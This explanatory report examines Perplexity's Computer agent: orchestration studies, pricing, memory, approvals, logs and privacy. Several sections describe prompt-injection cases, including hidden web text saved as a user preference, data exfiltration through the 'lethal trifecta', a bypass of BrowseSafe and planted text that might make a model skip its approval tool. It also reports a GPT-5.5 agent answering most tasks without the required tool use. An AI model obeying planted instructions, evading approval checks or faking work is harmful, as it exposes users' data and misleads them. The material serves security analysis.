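|---|---|---|---|
| Investigates carefully | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | −5.0 percentage points | 1.7 times |
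| Often answers without looking | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | +22.8 percentage points | 4.0 times |
| Gives up early | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | +1.8 percentage points | 2.3 times |

A single GPT-5.5 agent answered 54% of the tasks without using any tools, despite instructions to compute answers from the data. Orchestration corrected this because the planner asked for evidence and the specialists had to return it. The extra computing doesn't explain most of the gain. When the researchers forced the single agent to use a tool first, or to make as many calls as the orchestrated version, it closed at most 37% of the gap with that version. It tended to run one action and then repeat the answer it had already given.

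The careful models had no such habit for the verifier to correct, and it often made their results worse. It approved 87% of their wrong answers. With GPT-6 Astra, it sometimes made the opposite mistake and rejected good evidence. One question asked whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. Astra answered correctly in four calls when it worked without orchestration. With orchestration, the verifier rejected a table labeled "Fraud and Other" as data on fraud, and after 41 calls the system reported that nobody could determine the answer.

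Two of the findings apply to requests like the shop owner's. The careful models lost the most, 6 to 12 points, on tasks that combined a database with documents and web searches. Her request is much simpler, but it also combines private data with the web. Orchestrated agents also did worse on vague questions, because they stopped stating their assumptions. "Compare our prices" doesn't specify whether to include sale prices or delivery charges. A single agent might mention what it included, but a planner that passes the question through several specialists may lose that detail.

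The experiment did not test Perplexity's product, so its results don't transfer directly. Sourati and colleagues used the same model for every role in a given run, so they measured the effect of splitting up the work, not of mixing models from different companies. A verifier from another company might catch errors that the first model misses. Parallel sub-agents can also save time, which the accuracy and cost figures don't measure. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that orchestration automatically helps. GPT-5.5, which became Perplexity's default orchestrator in May, is in the group that gained the most, but GPT-6 Astra, which Perplexity added in September, is in the group that lost accuracy.

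### Prices and credits

Customers pay for Computer through a subscription and credits, which cost $1 per 100. The allowances in the table come from Perplexity's help page about credits, and the prices come from its page about the Perplexity Max plan and its *Enterprise Pricing and Billing*.

| Plan | Monthly price | Credits included each month | One-time bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | None | 4,000 |
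| Max | $200, or $2,000 a year | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| Enterprise Pro | $40 per user, or $400 a year | 500 | – |
| Enterprise Max | $325 per user, or $3,250 a year | 15,000 | – |

The bonuses expire after 30 days. The table leaves out the weekly allowance that paid Pro plans gained in November.

Perplexity lists a report comparing competitors' prices and features as a "complex" task that typically takes 350 to 950 credits, so the shop owner's comparison would cost $3.50 to $9.50. A Max subscriber could run 10 to 28 of these a month. The largest projects, such as video production or a dashboard with its own data collection, take 2,400 to 9,800 credits, so one of them can use nearly the whole monthly allowance. The figures for small tasks are less reliable because the same help page lists 15 to 70 credits in one place and 100 to 350 in another.

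When credits run out, tasks pause and later continue from the same point. Users can turn on automatic refills, which are off by default, and Max accounts have a monthly spending cap of $200 that the user can raise to $5,000. Perplexity returns the credits if a task fails because of an error on its side, but not if the task finishes with a poor result.

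## Memory of past tasks and work while the user is away

Using a language model doesn't change its parameters, so the model retains nothing from one task to the next. When Perplexity's agent seems to remember last week's work, other software has stored text about that work and included it in the model's input. People use "memory" for four different things in such a system.

| Kind of memory | What it holds | Where it is | How the user removes it |
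|---|---|---|---|
| Context of a session | The request, follow-ups, answers and sources | The user's history on Perplexity | Delete the session from History |
| Saved state of an unfinished task | The sandbox's files and running programs | Perplexity's cloud, for up to a week | Customers who hold their own encryption keys can revoke them; other controls are unclear |
| Facts and preferences kept across tasks | Short notes about the user and the user's work | Apparently Perplexity's cloud | Delete entries in the memory settings or in Brain |
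| Files the agent can reread | Reports, spreadsheets, templates | The Mac or a connected service | Delete the file or withdraw access to it |

*How Perplexity memory works*, by Mane, is the fullest public account of the notes kept across tasks. Its publisher, Supermemory, sells memory software to developers, but Mane checked the article against Perplexity's help center on October 16, 2026. Perplexity has two systems. Memory stores preferences, interests and personal details, and can also draw on past searches. Brain, which works only with Computer, builds a model of the user's projects, contacts and files. As of October, Brain was a research preview for Max and Enterprise Max subscribers and was not available on the Pro plan.

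Mane doesn't say where Perplexity stores either one. Both belong to the user's account, and Brain works in the background on material from cloud sessions, which suggests they are stored on Perplexity's servers. It is unclear whether the Mac also holds the saved memories in local-first mode. An offline task can't fetch them from a server, so it can use them only if the Mac has a copy.

According to Adversa AI, the cloud sandbox's data resets when a session ends, so the agent has to save anything it will need again somewhere else.

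### How a correction reaches next week's report

Suppose the owner of the garden shop wants a sales report every Monday, based on a spreadsheet on her office Mac. The first report is three pages of prose, with sales tax included in the figures. She replies that she wants a one-page table without the tax, and the agent redoes it. Her correction stays in the model's context for the rest of that session, but the next Monday's report starts in a new session whose context doesn't include it.

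The correction lasts only if a model writes it down. Perplexity says its Memory feature gives weight to how often a user asks about something, which may count against a correction made only once. Brain is better suited to this case because it learns from corrections as well as from sessions, connected tools and files created in Computer. It might save an entry such as "Weekly sales report: one-page table, amounts before tax". Each entry links to its source and is grouped under Concepts, Entities or Workstreams.

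Brain retrieves saved context only when a task calls for it, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity releases Brain Memory System for Perplexity Computer*, but how it searches is unclear. Two methods are common, and *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) combines them. A vector store represents the meaning of each note as a list of numbers, so a request for "Monday's sales summary" can match a note about the "weekly report". A graph store records relations, such as the owner's preference for tables, and lets the software follow them from one item to another. TestingCatalog describes a three-dimensional map of connections between Brain's topics, which looks like a graph but may only be a way of displaying the entries.

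Finally, the software adds the entry to the prompt, next to the new request. The model processes it like any other text in the prompt. When an answer draws on Memory, Perplexity lists Memory among the sources, so the owner can see when it was used.

Instead of relying on memory, she can write the format into the instructions for the recurring task, or keep a template on the Mac and tell the agent to follow it. These options are more dependable because memory works only if the software saves the correction and later uses it when it applies.

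### Inspecting, deleting and turning off memory

Settings > Memory has separate switches for using past searches, saving new notes, and Brain. The Manage memories page lists the saved notes, which the user can search and delete. Brain's entries are on the Memory page in Computer, where the user can also edit them.

On a personal account, turning Memory off doesn't erase what Perplexity has already saved. The user has to delete saved memories separately, and Perplexity may keep a log of deleted memories for up to 30 days, partly to stop the system from creating them again. On an enterprise account, disabling Memory deletes the existing entries. The organization owns its members' saved memories, and anyone who leaves loses access to them.

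The same fact can be stored in several places, so if the owner deletes the note about her report, the agent may still find the correction in an old session or in Brain. Mane suggests testing this by giving Perplexity a harmless invented detail, changing it later, and asking about it in a new session. If the old answer comes back, the sources should show which store it came from.

Perplexity neither uses memory in incognito sessions nor saves anything from them to memory. It may use the content of personal accounts' memories to improve its models. Its help article on Memory says a setting called AI Data Retention prevents this, but its articles on Brain and Enterprise describe the setting as covering only searches, so it is unclear whether the setting keeps memories out of training. Perplexity rules out training on Enterprise users' memories.

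### Scheduled and triggered work

The Monday report starts without a new request because the owner has scheduled it. Perplexity had a simpler version of this before Computer existed. TechPP (2025) described a feature called Tasks, which ran a user's prompt once or at a regular interval, from daily to yearly. Users could also set a price alert for a stock, which is a basic trigger because an event starts the task instead of a set time.

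Perplexity promised much broader triggers for Personal Computer. In March, The Next Web reported that the agent would monitor the Mac and services such as Gmail, Slack and GitHub for triggers, and continue work while the user was away. The report didn't specify which events would count as triggers, how often the agent would check for them, or whether the checks would run on the Mac or in the cloud.

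The last point determines what happens when the Mac is asleep. Anthropic says that in its Claude app, a local scheduled task runs only while the app is open and the computer is awake, but a cloud task runs even when the computer is off and can also start in response to a GitHub event. Personal Computer combines local and cloud work, so its cloud service could start the Monday report on time but still have to wait for the spreadsheet if the Mac is asleep.

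The agent can do most of the job before the owner returns. Adversa AI found that it can browse, run code, create sub-agents and run long background tasks without approval at each step, but needs confirmation to send, post, delete or buy. The agent could therefore read the spreadsheet, write the report and draft an email to her accountant, but would have to stop before sending it. It is unclear how long it waits for an answer and whether it continues with other steps in the meantime. In Anthropic's Cowork, a scheduled task that needs permission for a tool may wait or may finish without the tool. If Computer also finished without the tool, the owner could return to a completed report that had not been sent to her accountant.

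SPACE, the cloud sandbox, saves copies of a session, and the agent relies mainly on these to keep its progress after an interruption. It should lose little of its work in the sandbox after a crash. But restoring a copy doesn't undo changes made outside the sandbox. If the agent adds a row to an online spreadsheet and the session fails before the next save, the resumed agent may add the row again unless it checks first. A file on the Mac may also have changed while the task was paused.

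### Outdated facts and repeated errors

In June the owner's new accountant asks for figures with tax included, and the owner tells the agent. Brain may now hold two instructions about the same report, and the old one still matches Monday's request as well as it ever did. *PACMI* (2026) notes that a stale entry in an agent's memory can remain highly relevant to a search. The model therefore has to find the new entry and also choose it over the old one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) treats these as separate tasks because a system can succeed at the first and fail at the second.

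The change is harder to notice if nobody announces it. If the owner mentions in passing that she has moved the shop to another state, the agent should question its note about the local tax rate. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of inference with 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions on everyday topics. The models struggled to recognize that a change in one part of a user's life made related memories invalid, and they often accepted outdated assumptions contained in the questions.

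An experiment in *Experience Rot* (2026) measured how much outdated experience hurts agents' performance. The researchers used final tasks that agents completed only 3–10% of the time if they had not done an earlier, related task. They kept the experience in four forms: the conversation itself, a memory file that the agent wrote, the three best-matching entries from that memory, and a reusable script saved with the note. Valid experience made the final task possible in all four forms, but much of that gain disappeared when the experience was outdated.

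More experience made the problem worse. The researchers varied the number of earlier tasks in the conversation:

| Earlier tasks of the same kind | Success with outdated experience | Success with valid experience |
|---|---|---|
| One | 46% | 97–100% |
| Three | 33% | 97–100% |
| Ten | 26% | 97–100% |

The more often agents had used a tool, the more they relied on what they had learned about it. A year of identical Monday reports could likewise make it harder for the agent to adjust to the June change. However, the experiment didn't test Perplexity's product, and these figures are for experience kept as text in the conversation rather than in a separate memory store. Agents with outdated experience still did better than agents with none, which succeeded at most 10% of the time.

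A memory can also be wrong from the start. If the agent once left out refunds by mistake, and a model summarizes that session as "the report excludes refunds", next week's report will leave them out too and become further evidence for the rule. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes this loop, in which a faulty rule shapes later work and the system writes it into memory again, but notes that errors don't inevitably grow this way.

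Repeated summarizing creates its own errors. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent whose model kept rewriting its memory reached 43.2% accuracy. Adding new lessons without rewriting the old ones raised this to 50.0%, and keeping only the raw records of past attempts raised it to 76.6%. The rewriting model grouped unrelated cases and turned narrow lessons into general rules. It isn't clear whether Brain rewrites its entries or only adds to them.

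Brain's links to its sources should help here, because the owner can open the session behind an entry and see that she never asked to exclude refunds. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) makes a case for giving the agent the same access. The researchers looked at tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with it, and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the causes. The model traced 52% of the failures to a memory the agent had followed, most often because the memory itself was wrong. In one case, the record of the earlier run contradicted the rule the system had drawn from it, so an agent that checked the record could have caught the mistake. It is also unclear whether Computer's agent follows Brain's links before it acts on an entry.

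### Planted text and private details

Prompt injection normally threatens the task in which the agent reads the planted text, but memory can extend the threat to later tasks. For example, a supplier's web page might contain hidden text telling the agent to recommend that supplier in every report. If a model saves this instruction as one of the owner's preferences, it can affect later reports even after the supplier takes the page down. Adversa AI found no documented check on the integrity of what Computer writes to memory. Perplexity may have one that it hasn't described, but for now the owner's best protection is to read the memory entries and delete any she doesn't recognize.

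An agent can reveal private details even without an attacker. It might read the garden shop's supplier costs to calculate profit, for example, and later include them in a price list for customers. *PiSAs* (2026), a study of privacy in systems with several users, describes this problem as cross-task leakage, in which an agent properly reads something for one task and improperly reveals it in another. The study cites 2025 research that found more violations as tasks accumulated.

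Wang and colleagues measured a simple form of this using 100 invented users, each with 21 past conversations containing personal details and preferences. They asked a model 54 new questions per user, some of which needed only a preference, such as a favorite kind of food. When the model received the user's entire history, 16% of its answers to these preference questions exposed an exact private value, such as a home address. The researchers' own system reduced the rate to 0.33%. Its searchable notes contain only masked or generalized versions of private values. It stores the exact values separately and retrieves them only if the task needs them and the user agrees.

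The separation had little downside. The system used 26–31% as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as using the full history did, though it failed to ask permission in 8–16% of the cases that called for it. The users were synthetic, and the measure counted only exact values, so an answer that hinted at an illness without naming it would have passed.

Perplexity's design falls between the two that Wang and colleagues compared. It retrieves selected memories instead of the whole history, and the company says it has taken steps to limit how much health and financial information Memory retains. The Privacy Gate, its on-device check for private information, may also keep some details from reaching the cloud.

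A shared project in Computer can have a Brain that every member sees. The project's owner decides whether sessions also draw on the personal memory of whoever starts them. If that setting is on, a detail from one member's private work could end up in a document for the whole team.

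## Approvals, logs and defenses against hijacking

When Perplexity announced Personal Computer, it promised user approval for sensitive actions, a record of every session, and a kill switch to stop the agent. By the April release it was also advertising a sandbox. These safeguards take effect at different times, so one may catch a mistake that another misses.

### What each safeguard does

An approval request stops the agent before it acts, so the user can catch any mistake visible in the request, such as a payment of $5,000 for a $500 invoice. Perplexity hasn't published the list of actions that count as sensitive. *What is Personal Computer?*, a Perplexity help page by Castellano, mentions on-device authorization for "sensitive steps" without naming any. Adversa AI lists sending, posting, deleting and buying, but adds that the check doesn't restrict workflows started by a connector. According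 to OODA Loop's *Perplexity pitches a more secure OpenClaw*, the user has to confirm all actions. That is probably wrong, because an agent that asked before every click could not work overnight.

Anthropic is more specific about its browser extension, so users know in advance what the agent may do without asking. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization, even on a website where the user has given it lasting permission to act.

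The session record helps after something has gone wrong. Perplexity promised one for every session, but the details it has published are about business customers. According to Perplexity's *Audit Logs*, the logs are available only to organizations with at least 50 seats or at least one Enterprise Max user. Perplexity sends each entry in real time to a server that the customer chooses, so losing the Mac doesn't destroy the log. The listed events include logins, queries, answers, file uploads and actions by Comet's agent, but none is specific to renaming, editing or deleting a file on a Mac.

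Such changes may still appear under a more general entry, since Perplexity's *Computer for Enterprise* says the logs capture all Computer activity, including task execution and connector use. Perplexity's help pages are also inconsistent about whether the logs include answers. The audit log page says they include the full text of answers, while *Using the Connector for Slack* says they track neither answers nor the specific Slack documents used to produce them. Individual subscribers get only a basic activity history, according to Adversa.

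The kill switch works while a task is running. Castellano says users can also pause a task on a Mac mini from an iPhone or another device. Both controls depend on someone noticing the problem, which is unlikely in the middle of the night, and neither reverses what the agent has already done. It is unclear whether the kill switch also stops sub-agents in the cloud, or how quickly it takes effect if the Mac has lost its connection.

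Throughout a task, the sandbox serves mainly to contain faulty or malicious code. According to MacTech, "the planning and execution of heavier tasks" take place in Perplexity's cloud sandbox. Adversa reports that the sandbox's network traffic passes through a proxy, which lets code contact only certain domains but doesn't inspect the data that code sends. Castellano says the agent's actions in general take place in an isolated sandbox, but edits to existing files on the Mac change the originals. Perplexity hasn't published which actions take place in the sandbox.

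### A deleted folder, a misdirected email and a private file

Suppose the owner of the garden shop asks the agent to clear out old files, email a price list to a customer, and find last year's supplier contract, and the agent makes a mistake with each request.

| Safeguard | It deletes the wrong folder | It emails the wrong person | It reads the payroll file into a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Should ask first | Should ask first | Probably doesn't ask |
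| Session record | May show which folder it deleted | Should show that it sent a message | May show that it opened the file |
| Kill switch | Saves anything not yet deleted | Helps only before the email goes out | Helps only before the contents leave the Mac |
| Sandbox | Helps only if the agent works on a copy | Doesn't help | Keeps the contents from other customers but not from Perplexity |

The approval request for the folder helps only if the owner recognizes what she is about to lose. "Delete Receipts 2024?" may sound harmless to someone who has forgotten that the folder holds the only copies. The request may also not appear at all if the agent causes the same loss another way, such as by saving an empty file over a full one. It is unclear whether Perplexity treats that as a deletion. A separate backup of the Mac is better protection than any of the four safeguards.

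The address is the most important part of the email to check. If the owner has two customers named Anna Weber, she has to notice which one the agent picked before the email goes out.

The payroll file is the hardest case because Adversa's list of gated actions doesn't include reading. When the agent opens the file while looking for the contract, the contents go to a cloud model. That is a disclosure even if the agent never sends, deletes or buys anything. The owner can prevent it by not giving the app access to the folder, or by using one of the later local modes.

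### How planted text takes over an agent

In those cases the agent made mistakes on its own. Prompt injection, by contrast, is an attack in which someone plants text in a web page, email or file so that the agent treats it as instructions. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's Mac or account, only for the agent to read the text while working.

The danger is greatest when an agent has private data, reads content from strangers and can send information out. Adversa calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and finds all three parts in Perplexity Computer's default configuration. The shop owner's agent also has all three, because it can read her accounts, visits other companies' websites and can write emails. An attacker could plant an instruction on one of those websites to try to make the agent email figures from her accounts to a stranger.

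Removing any one part makes this kind of theft much harder. For example, the owner could run her web research in a task that has no access to her files. She could also rely on the approval check for emails, but that covers only one way for data to leave. Adversa counts the browser as another, because visiting a web page sends information to whoever runs the site. NVIDIA's *Where Secure Agent Workspace Fits* points out that removing one part limits data theft but not other harm. An agent that can't send anything out can still follow a planted instruction to delete files.

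### Perplexity's analysis for NIST

*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is Perplexity's most detailed account of these risks. It is a submission to NIST, the US standards institute, dated March 9, 2026, two days before the company announced Personal Computer. All four authors work for Perplexity, and two are also at Purdue University. The paper starts from an old principle of computer security, keeping code apart from data. For instance, a spreadsheet program should display the text in a cell, not run it as a program.

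Language models don't have a firm boundary of this kind because their instructions are ordinary text. Developers mark which parts of the input come from the company, the user or an outside source, but the software joins everything into one sequence before the model processes it. Training teaches the model to give some parts priority, but nothing in its design forces it to do so, and it tends to favor the last instruction.

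Li and colleagues also describe the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority is tricked into using that authority for someone else. The risk grows when agents give each other work, because an agent with few permissions can pass a planted instruction to one with many. In Personal Computer, a sub-agent that reads websites might save notes containing such an instruction, and another sub-agent with access to the Mac might act on it. Each would be doing its assigned job, and it would be hard to establish which one was responsible.

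No single defense is reliable, so the submission recommends several layers. The outermost layer scans incoming text for attacks. Its main difficulty is that attacks are rare. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches every attack but also flags 1% of harmless pages. Out of 10,000 pages, it will flag about 101, and 100 of those will be false alarms. If the agent skips every flagged page, it loses a lot of useful material. If it asks the user each time, they will soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

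The next layer is training the model to resist hijacking. The layer after that limits how the system executes a task. Li and colleagues give the example of CaMeL, a research design with two models. One receives only the user's request and writes the plan, while the other reads outside content but can't choose actions. A planted instruction might then corrupt a fact in the report without adding a step to the plan. This works less well for open-ended tasks, where nobody can specify every legitimate plan in advance. Perplexity's orchestrator revises its plan as it goes, so CaMeL's approach would be especially hard to apply to it.

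The last layer consists of fixed rules in ordinary code, which "block prohibited actions regardless of what the LLM produces". A rule might limit an agent to ten file deletions an hour or allow payments only to listed suppliers. If an undetected planted instruction leads the model to try to delete a thousand files, the code still stops it after ten.

### Which layers Personal Computer has

The submission makes general recommendations and does not describe Personal Computer's defenses. Other sources show at least part of each layer in Perplexity's products, but mostly in Comet and the cloud service.

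| Layer | What Perplexity is known to have | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning of incoming text | BrowseSafe, a detector for planted instructions | Whether it scans files on the Mac |
| Resistance in the model | Whatever the makers of the models have trained into them | How much protection changes when the orchestrator changes |
| Limits on execution | A cloud sandbox with restricted network access | Whether outside text can influence which tools the agent uses on the Mac |
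| Fixed rules | Approval checks, and controls that let administrators turn connectors off | Whether code or the model decides when to ask for approval |

BrowseSafe is a model based on Alibaba's open Qwen3. Perplexity built a test for it with 14,719 examples, covering 11 types of attack and nine places to hide them, according to CIOL's *Perplexity Introduces BrowseSafe to Secure AI Browsing from Hidden Threats*. The examples include harmless pages that look suspicious, such as those with computer code, because earlier detectors often reacted to keywords alone. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reports that Perplexity considered existing tests too simple, since real websites are messy and offer more places to hide an attack.

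This test is more realistic, but its examples are fixed. Li and colleagues warn that fixed tests can make a system look safer than it is, because real attackers change their methods once they know the defense. Adversa reports that researchers got past BrowseSafe using text planted in a calendar invitation.

The public record is weakest on the approval check. Adversa describes it as a tool called confirm_action, and in agent software the model usually chooses when to use a tool. If that is the case here, planted text could cause the model to skip the check. If ordinary code intercepts every deletion and waits for the user's answer, the check is the kind of fixed rule that Li and colleagues recommend. Adversa found no documented way to bypass the check in a single step, but that doesn't show which design Perplexity uses. The macOS permissions are fixed rules, but Apple enforces them, and they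 are too broad to separate good deletions from bad ones.

Li and colleagues also note that some systems confine an agent that controls a desktop to a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges. Personal Computer, by contrast, is meant to work with the user's real files and apps. Running it on a separate Mac mini comes closer to the recommended setup if the owner keeps the machine nearly empty and logs in to few accounts, but those limits also remove much of the reason to use the product.

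### Approval fatigue

Approval checks work only if people read the requests. Li and colleagues warn that frequent requests may tire users, who then approve without looking carefully. They argue for this but don't measure it. The concern is plausible for Personal Computer because its requests are repetitive and almost always harmless. After approving the same Monday email every week for a year, an owner has little reason to check the address and could miss a wrong one.

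The drawback of asking less often is that the agent does more without supervision. Li and colleagues suggest that users set a level of risk above which the agent must ask, and that periodic summaries of its actions replace some of the interruptions. They also suggest that the agent learn from past approvals when it needs to ask. This could backfire, because the agent would learn from a tired user's careless approvals as well as from careful ones.

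Even a careful user can approve a harmful action if the approval request describes it inaccurately. The description may be misleading if the model that writes it has read planted text. A request would be safer if it showed the recipient, attachment or file path taken directly from the action. Perplexity hasn't published how it composes its approval requests.

### Published findings against Comet

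Since August 2025, several security companies have found serious flaws in Comet. The table is based on Adversa's summary, except for Brave's finding, which comes from The Decoder.

| Found by | Problem | Perplexity's response |
|---|---|---|
| Brave, August 2025 | Hidden text on a web page could make the assistant reveal email addresses and one-time passwords | Perplexity later built BrowseSafe against this type of attack |
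| Hacktron, August 2025 | After one click by the user, an attacker could reach files and data from other websites | Fixed within 24 hours; Perplexity paid a $6,000 reward |
| SquareX, November 2025 | A hidden interface in Comet's built-in extensions allowed commands on the user's computer without consent | Fixed after publication, without an announcement |
| Zenity Labs, March 2026 | Planted text could lead to stolen files, stolen 1Password credentials or the takeover of an account | Fixed the file theft in February 2026; Adversa gives no date for the other two |

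Brave makes a competing browser, and the other three companies work in security, so all of them gain from publicity about such flaws. But Perplexity's fixes and its payment to Hacktron suggest that at least some of the problems were real.

Only the findings by Brave and Zenity clearly involve prompt injection. Hacktron and SquareX found flaws in the browser's code, which a more resistant model would not have prevented. Zenity's file-theft attack is the most relevant to Personal Computer because it combined outside text with files on the user's machine and needed no click from the user. The 1Password finding shows that hiding passwords from the model may not protect them if an attacker can make the agent misuse the software that holds them.

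These findings are relevant to Personal Computer because its agent can operate Comet and so depends on the browser's security, although none of them came from a test of Personal Computer. Perplexity fixed at least three of the flaws, but Brave and Zenity demonstrated that planted text could expose private data in a released browser.

### Outside security ratings

Adversa bases its rating of Perplexity Computer on published research, vulnerability records and Perplexity's own documents, and describes no tests of its own. It gives the product's defenses 9 points out of 15. The lowest score, zero out of three, is for checks on what the agent sends out, because Adversa found no documented filter that removes passwords or private data. It cites as evidence a 2025 flaw in which shared chat links exposed the tokens that keep a user logged in.

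A score of zero here means that Adversa found no documentation of a filter, but Perplexity may still have one. Scores based on documents also favor companies that write a lot about their security. Adversa sells security testing for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to their risks.

United Nations University's *Perplexity Comet* judges the browser more harshly, from an organization's point of view. It objects that Comet can use all of a person's logged-in sessions, including administrator accounts, and that auditors will attribute the agent's actions to that person. It also says Comet has no audit trail, but this is no longer true for every customer, since Perplexity's enterprise logs now have an entry for actions by Comet's agent. The objection about sessions still applies to Personal Computer.

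### Retention, training and sharing of data

Perplexity's terms protect business customers better than individual users. The company says it never uses enterprise data to train AI models, and that Computer keeps and deletes data according to the settings the customer's administrator chooses. On a personal account, Perplexity may use data to improve its models unless the user turns off the AI Data Retention setting, whose exact scope is unclear. These terms matter more for Personal Computer than for a search engine because the data can include any file the agent opens.

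These are promises about what Perplexity does with data it already has, and the user can't check them from the Mac. Two proposed class actions filed in 2026, neither about Personal Computer, accused the company of breaking its privacy promises.

David Noel, at first anonymously, sued Perplexity, Meta and Google on March 31. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026) reported that the complaint alleged trackers on Perplexity's site gave Meta and Google full access to users' conversations with its search engine. The complaint called Incognito mode a "sham" because the sharing allegedly continued there, according to Tech Policy Press' *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In*. Perplexity's chief communications officer, Jesse Dwyer, told Mountain View Voice that nobody had served the company with such a lawsuit, so it could not verify the claims.

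Noel dropped the case on May 1, before any defendant had answered the complaint. PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026) explains that the dismissal was without prejudice, so Noel can sue again over the same claims. No court ruled on whether the trackers did what the complaint alleged.

In the newer case, two California users sued on November 27, alleging that the Comet browser sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even after they had turned off its access to their browsing history. Chen (2026) also reported the suit in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint, *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026), the addresses included search terms, and Comet sent them with identifiers for the device and the visitor. The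 plaintiffs say this happened while they were banking online and researching medical conditions and child custody, though they never opened the AI assistant.

The plaintiffs suggest that Comet uses the address for an innocent purpose, to prepare suggested questions about the page, but they argue that this can't justify sending it while the assistant's panel is closed. They also quote a promise in Comet's settings that it sends data to Perplexity "only when necessary to complete your request". Their complaint includes no independent test results and doesn't specify which versions of Comet it describes. As of late November, Perplexity had not answered the complaint and the court had not ruled on any of the claims.

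## Hybrid compute: dividing one task between cloud and Mac

Until September 2026, a cloud model had to read almost any file that Personal Computer worked on. Hybrid compute lets a smaller model on the Mac read private files instead, while a cloud model still plans the task. Users have to choose the feature and download a local model, which takes one click in Perplexity's Mac app. Enterprise customers have to opt in, according to Nuñez's *Your files stay put* (2026).

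### From request to result

According to Voorhees, the user picks the cloud model that acts as orchestrator, and Perplexity picks the other frontier models that help it. As before, the orchestrator splits the task into subtasks. It keeps web research, long-range planning and difficult reasoning in the cloud, and sends work that involves private files, local data or actions on the device to a sub-agent on the Mac.

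Separately, the Privacy Gate checks text before it leaves the Mac. It uses a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, which Perplexity trained to find names, addresses, account numbers and secrets. MacTech reports that the gate covers prompts, tool outputs, memory and logs. Checking only the prompt would miss private data in the files the agent reads, such as customers' names in a folder of complaints it was asked to summarize.

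The app then shows the user what it has flagged. According to Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI*, users can review the list of files before the work begins, in case the gate missed something important. The flagged material has three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What the cloud receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The local model handles it | At most the local model's result | Finding the late payers in a customer list |
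| The app sends it with stand-ins | The text, with invented labels for names and numbers | Drafting a payment reminder |
| The user approves sending it as it is | The original text | Analyzing a contract that needs the best available model |

With stand-ins, "Remind Maria Lopez about account 55-1029" might become "Remind PERSON_1 about ACCOUNT_1". The cloud model writes the letter using the labels, and the app restores the real details when the answer comes back. This works only if the task doesn't require the model to see the details. For example, the model can't check whether an address is inside the delivery area if it receives only a label.

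Accounts differ on how much the user decides. Perplexity's website, as quoted by Hall in *Perplexity launches privacy-minded 'hybrid compute' AI feature for Mac*, describes the swap as automatic, while Nuñez and Voorhees report that the user chooses between the local model and the cloud. Cult of Mac's *Perplexity Hybrid Compute splits AI tasks between your Mac and the cloud* lists four separate options, including masking, asking for consent and refusing the action. Passwords, card numbers and government IDs get the strictest treatment. The accounts are compatible if the app follows fixed rules for some kinds of data and asks the user about others, but it is unclear which kinds it would ask about.

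Seatbelt, a sandboxing system built into macOS, limits what the local sub-agent can do. Jon Staff, who leads Perplexity's Mac and iPhone engineering, told reporters that when Seatbelt blocks an action, the user gets a request for permission.

Finally, the service combines the local and cloud work into one result. In one Perplexity demonstration, an agent revised a private equity firm's financial model against confidential projections and updated a slide deck. It ran for about 40 minutes without human input, which suggests that users can make the privacy choices at the start.

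### Which steps move in the shop owner's task

Perplexity demonstrated a task much like the garden shop owner's price comparison. The founder of a pottery shop used her iPhone to ask for a marketing analysis while riding in an Uber. The agent requested access to the Mac in her studio. A local sub-agent on that Mac processed customer interviews and revenue data, and cloud models researched competitors' prices.

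In the garden shop example, the request, the planning and the web searches stay where they were. The changes below are inferences from Perplexity's description.

| Step | Before September | With hybrid compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Reading the price list | The Mac opens the file and a cloud model reads it | A local model reads it on the Mac |
| 5. Comparing the prices | Cloud | Mac, using public prices that the cloud sends down |
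| 7. Producing the spreadsheet | Cloud, which sends it to the Mac | Mac |

Both the request she types on her phone and the summary she gets back probably still pass through Perplexity's servers. Because the Privacy Gate runs on the Mac, it may not check the request before it reaches the cloud.

The gate may not flag her price list either, because it mainly detects personal information. The list stays on the Mac if the orchestrator assigns that step to the local sub-agent, or if she chooses to keep it there when she reviews the files.

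### What changed after the June announcement

Perplexity had announced a different design with Intel on June 2 at Computex, the computer trade show in Taipei. Riethmüller's *Perplexity automatically distributes AI computing power between device and cloud* describes a compact model on the user's machine that would decide which parts of a request stayed there, so users would not have to choose in advance. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity announces hybrid AI system*, the goal was to optimize accuracy, privacy and energy efficiency together. An easy question could therefore stay on the device even if it contained nothing private.

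| | June plan | September release |
|---|---|---|
| What assigns the steps | A small local model | A frontier model in the cloud, plus a local check on outgoing text |
| Basis for the choice | Privacy, difficulty and efficiency | Mainly privacy, and whether a step needs the Mac |
| User's role | None required | Decides what happens to flagged material |
| Hardware | Intel, Nvidia's RTX Spark and other chips | Macs with Apple silicon |
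| Date | July | September 1 |

Moving the planner to the cloud is the most important change. A local planner could have handled some requests without sending them to a cloud model, but hybrid compute sends at least a masked version of every request to one.

Riethmüller, The Decoder and Chowdhry (2026), in *Perplexity Announces First Hybrid Local-Server Inference Orchestrator For Personal Computer*, all gave July as the planned start, so the September release was late.

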